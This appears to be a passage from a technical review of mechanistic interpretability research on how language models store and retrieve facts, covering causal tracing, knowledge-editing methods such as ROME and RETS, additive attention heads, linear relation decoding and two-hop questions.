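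Separate tables of facts for each language could also produce poor transfer, but the pattern of errors should differ. If a Persian name doesn't lead to the entity state, the model should fail on all the facts about that person that it knows only from English. If the name does lead there, most of those facts should become available together. With separate tables, learning one fact in Persian would do little for the others. The Persian dataset can't distinguish these patterns well because its 500 facts cover 437 subjects, so most subjects have only one fact.

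A modified version of the training study could test the link more directly by removing all Persian sentences about a subject, as before, but adding a few lines that only pair the Persian name with the English one. If Persian accuracy then rose close to the level reached with the complete text, the missing link would explain most of the poor transfer. If it stayed near 32%, the model would need to learn the facts again in Persian, or would fail to express them there. Inserting the state from the English name at the last token of the Persian name would help separate these possibilities, because it supplies the entity state without relying on the model to link the two names.

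## How the relation selects the attribute

The states at "le", the last token of the name, are the same in "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by", because the relation comes after the name. The early site can therefore at most supply both the city and the architect, and something that depends on the later words must then select one.

The three readings differ on where this choice happens. If upper attention layers only copy what the middle MLPs have retrieved, as Meng and colleagues proposed, the last token should receive the same set of attributes in both prompts, and later layers have to select one. If attention extracts a single attribute, as Geva and colleagues proposed, the last token should receive "Seattle" in one prompt and the architect in the other. A lookup keyed to subject and relation together, like the memory that Huang and colleagues constructed,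 could not happen until the end of the prompt.

### Damaging the question instead of the name

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, turned the original causal trace around. They left the subject intact, added noise to the tokens that express the relation, and restored MLP or attention outputs at one position at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts and all layers, the indirect effect was, in percentage points:

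| Restored position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Middle relation tokens | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

The last relation token clearly has the strongest effect in the two GPT models. But it is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so a strong effect in the upper layers was inevitable. The design can't distinguish a site specific to relations from the late site. Adding a few neutral words after the relation would help separate the two.

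MLP outputs at the last token mattered from the early layers up to the middle-late ones. The original trace couldn't have revealed the effect in the early layers, because it damaged only the subject, and little subject information has reached the last token by then. These early MLPs seem to process the question first, which fits Agarwal's finding that the relation takes effect at the last token before the entity does.

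To see what this processing produces, Liu and colleagues collected 200 possible answers for each relation from Wikidata, such as languages for "is a native speaker of", and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens in the last token's state were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until layer 36 and then levelled off. Removing MLP outputs lowered it much more than removing attention outputs. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top tokens at layer 35 include "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit", "Hindi" and "Italian", which are all suitable answers but can't all be true of him.

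The researchers conclude that the model extracts the answer from these relation attributes. They support this with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the answer's rank and the share of relation attributes across GPT-2 XL's layers. But both improve with depth, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other.

### Edits that spill over into other questions

An edit at the last subject token changes a state that the model uses for every question that follows the name. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by asking edited models for other facts about the same subject. Their score, relation specificity, is the share of these prompts in which the original answer is still more likely than the inserted object. They compared ROME with their own method, RETS, which edits an MLP at the last relation token (layer 36 in GPT-2 XL and 18 in GPT-J).

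| Model and method | Reworded prompts | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

After ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the inserted object ranked above the right answer in almost 59% of questions about something else. In one example, an edit that changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese also changed his club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. The edited model still answered the question about his club with a football club, so the relation still determined the kind of answer. The edit had apparently linked the subject's state to China in general, not just to the language.

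RETS has the opposite weakness. Without an extra constraint that protects other subjects, its score on those subjects in GPT-2 XL falls from 68.6 to 35.1. The neuron activity that serves as its key is more similar between prompts about different subjects with the same relation (average cosine similarity 0.54) than between rewordings of the same fact (0.39), so the key at the end of the prompt depends heavily on the wording of the question.

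An unedited model can associate Messi with a language, a country and a club without giving the same answer to questions about all three, so ROME's spillover doesn't show that models normally store one answer per subject. The vector ROME inserts seems to lack whatever keeps ordinary attributes apart. This is unsurprising, because little in ROME's search for the vector limits its effect on questions about clubs.

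### Adding two sets of candidates

A model can select an attribute by adding the separate effects of the subject and the relation on each possible answer's score. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, in *Summing Up the Facts*, found evidence of this in Pythia-2.8b, a 2023 model, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The subject raises the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation raises the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. "Italy" has the highest total because it gets both increases.

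They measured how much each attention head at the last token directly raises or lowers the score of a possible answer, and divided that contribution between the subject's tokens and the relation's. This gave them four mechanisms:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer from the subject as from the relation.
- Relation heads show the reverse ratio and promote many possible answers to the question.
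- Mixed heads draw on both and usually favour the right answer.
- MLP layers at the last token raise many possible answers to the question, without favouring the right one.

The subject heads are the most relevant to the dispute because they promote the same attribute whatever the prompt asks for, much as the copying account predicts. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still promote "basketball", which the researchers call misfiring. Relation heads promote many cities for any prompt about a capital, with little variation between countries.

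A made-up example shows how the sum can still select an attribute. Suppose the Colosseum adds 3 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and "is in the country of" adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". The totals are 5 for "Italy", 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Spain". If the relation is "is in the city of" instead, the subject's contribution stays the same, but the 2 points go to "Rome" and other cities, so "Rome" has the highest total.

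The separation is less clean in practice. Information about the subject also reaches the relation's tokens, so a contribution that appears to come from "country of" may partly reflect the Colosseum. The question also affects some subject heads indirectly, by changing how strongly they attend to the subject. The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

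Pure addition also cannot produce the right answers for some sets of facts. Suppose Ada was born in Paris and died in London, and Ben was born in London and died in Paris. If the score of "Paris" minus the score of "London" is a number for the person plus a number for the question, Ada's two answers are both right only if the birth question has a higher number than the death question, and Ben's only if it has a lower one. No pair of numbers works for both people, so if a model answers all four questions correctly, the question must change what the model reads from the person's state.

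### Reading a relation with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how simple that reading step can be. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a constant vector b that turn the subject's state s into the state from which the model predicts the answer:

answer state ≈ βWs + b

They derived W from the model instead of training W. For eight example subjects, they calculated how small changes in s would change the final state, then averaged the results. The factor β corrects a tendency to underestimate the size of the change. A map counts as faithful for a subject if its top token matches the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. However, the tests used only facts that the model knew.

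In GPT-J, the linear maps matched the model for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. For company CEOs, no linear method tested matched the model in more than 6% of cases, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The maps also worked poorly when applied to the raw embedding of the subject's last token, so the early layers must contribute something the maps need.

The maps can also be inverted to edit the model's answers. Hernandez and colleagues used the inverse of the map for musical instruments to calculate how to change the state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Inserting the changed state often produced the intended answer, and for almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. This makes it less likely that the map detects information the model never uses.

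In another experiment, the researchers wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the capital again. GPT-J's top prediction was correct in only 2% of cases. Applying the map to the state at the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer in 54%. So the map can often still recover "London" from the state at "England" when the model produces "Oslo". This is hard to explain if the late site only copies an answer from the subject.

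But a successful map doesn't prove that "trumpet" is already present at "Davis". W summarises everything the model does between the subject's state and the answer, so it could also reflect an association in the weights of a later layer. The failure with CEOs suggests that the maps mostly read properties shared by many subjects, but it doesn't show which layer those properties first appear in.

### What the maps have in common

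*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea of shared properties. It applied each map to the subjects of every other relation, mainly in GPT-J, and several maps had accuracies above 0.7 on relations they were not fitted to. Maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both seem to extract a general "country of" property. Some overlaps were only about spelling. A map that returns a word's first letter also helped with superlatives, probably because words like "tall" and "tallest" begin alike.

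The maps overlap so much that Christ and colleagues could replace all 47, about 788 million numbers, with a shared structure of less than one million and get better accuracy on the data they had used to fit it. On new subjects, accuracy averaged only 0.42 over an extended set of 79 relations, against 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. A map that gets a person's country right may therefore capture little more about the person than a rough origin.

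Two papers from 2026 report more linear structure than the 2023 maps showed. Ravfogel and colleagues used probes with more facts per relation and found linear encoding of the answer token's output vector, where earlier work had reported none. Besides facts about people, the probes worked for facts about companies, buildings and films, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.58, 0.56 and 0.44 at the best layer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) fits the whole predicted distribution instead of a single answer and finds that models encode relational properties largely linearly, especially verb tense.

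### One subject under two relations

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, came closest to testing the same subject under two relations. In OLMo-3-7B, they split each map into the term that depends on the subject, βWs, and the constant b. They then combined the constant for one question with the subject term for another. The countries in the test all have a capital that isn't their largest city, so the two questions about them have different answers. The numbers are correct answers:

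| Question | Its own subject term | The other question's subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position played (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport played (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Exchanging the subject terms had little effect except for largest cities. In these maps, then, the constant accounts for most of the difference between the questions, and the subject term works for either one. This fits the additive account well. It also shows that one subject state can support at least two answers. For the countries, the constant could not have supplied either answer by itself.

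These pairs are easy cases for addition, though, because the questions have different typical answers. Toronto is Canada's largest city but not its capital, and "goalkeeper" isn't a sport. Birthplaces and places of death would be a harder test because the same cities can answer both questions. The linear maps were also incomplete. OLMo-3-7B answered both questions correctly for all 22 countries, but its maps got only 12 right for each question.

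Rohweder and colleagues also tried to predict which relations would have good maps without using the relation. They followed each subject with the neutral phrase "is known for" and measured how highly the model ranked the relation's answer. Over 28 relations, this score correlated with how well the maps worked (rank correlation 0.74). The map for a country's capital, which the model readily associates with the country, matched the model 87.5% of the time, while the map for a person's father matched only 7.5%. They suggest that a relation is easy to read when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent.

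The attributes rate that Geva and colleagues introduced did not predict how well the linear maps worked. Its correlation with their success was between −0.55 and 0.00 in the seven models tested. A linear map may therefore fail to recover a particular attribute from a state even when many of the state's top tokens are related to the subject.

Some subjects' states suggest the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the strongest association was "whistlebl", which the researchers trace to a law firm called Thommessen, known for digital whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. These examples are consistent with a lookup that depends mostly on the last tokens of a name. A state can therefore supply answers to many questions and still depend on how the name is written, or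 even reflect a different entity with a similar name.

### Questions in two steps

If a fact is attached to an entity rather than to its name, a model should be able to use it when the prompt only describes the entity. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't name John Lennon, so to answer it in two steps, a model must identify him and then retrieve Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models. They discarded questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt removed, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

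Here "The performer of" comes before "Imagine", so the model can choose the relevant attribute at the subject's own token. To test this, the researchers used the method from *Patchscopes* to have the model describe the state at "Imagine". For questions answered correctly, the description included the middle entity in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In the five smaller models, the middle entity first appeared in the description at layers 5 to 9 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last token around layers 13 to 17. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the averages were 27 for the middle entity and 31 for the final answer.

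This supports the idea that the model identifies Lennon first and finds his wife later, but with two reservations. The state at "Imagine" might contain "John Lennon" even if the prompt asked for the song's release year, since a performer is an obvious attribute of a song. Also, at the last token, the middle entity became readable slightly later on average than the final answer in three of the four Llama models. The two averages cover different questions, so they neither contradict nor confirm the proposed order at that token.

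Biran and colleagues then studied questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. They suspected that the model identified Lennon too late, after the layers that could have supplied his wife. To leave more layers for the second step, they copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token and let the model continue. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. The highest figure came from Pythia 6.9B, with the state copied at the last token of the first step.

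The rates are upper limits on what such a repair could achieve, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 combinations, so some successes may be luck. A fair comparison would count how often the same search produces some other plausible name.

Repairs at the last token are the most relevant to reuse. They fixed 36% to 62% of the failures and worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers back into the lower ones. A lookup that accepts only the tokens "John Lennon" would find no match at the last token, so the lower layers seem able to use a state that the model derived from a song title. However, that state may already contain a weak trace of "Yoko Ono" that the extra layers only strengthen.

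The original failures are evidence in the other direction. In each one, the model recalled the second fact when the prompt named the person, but couldn't apply it when it had to identify the person from a description.
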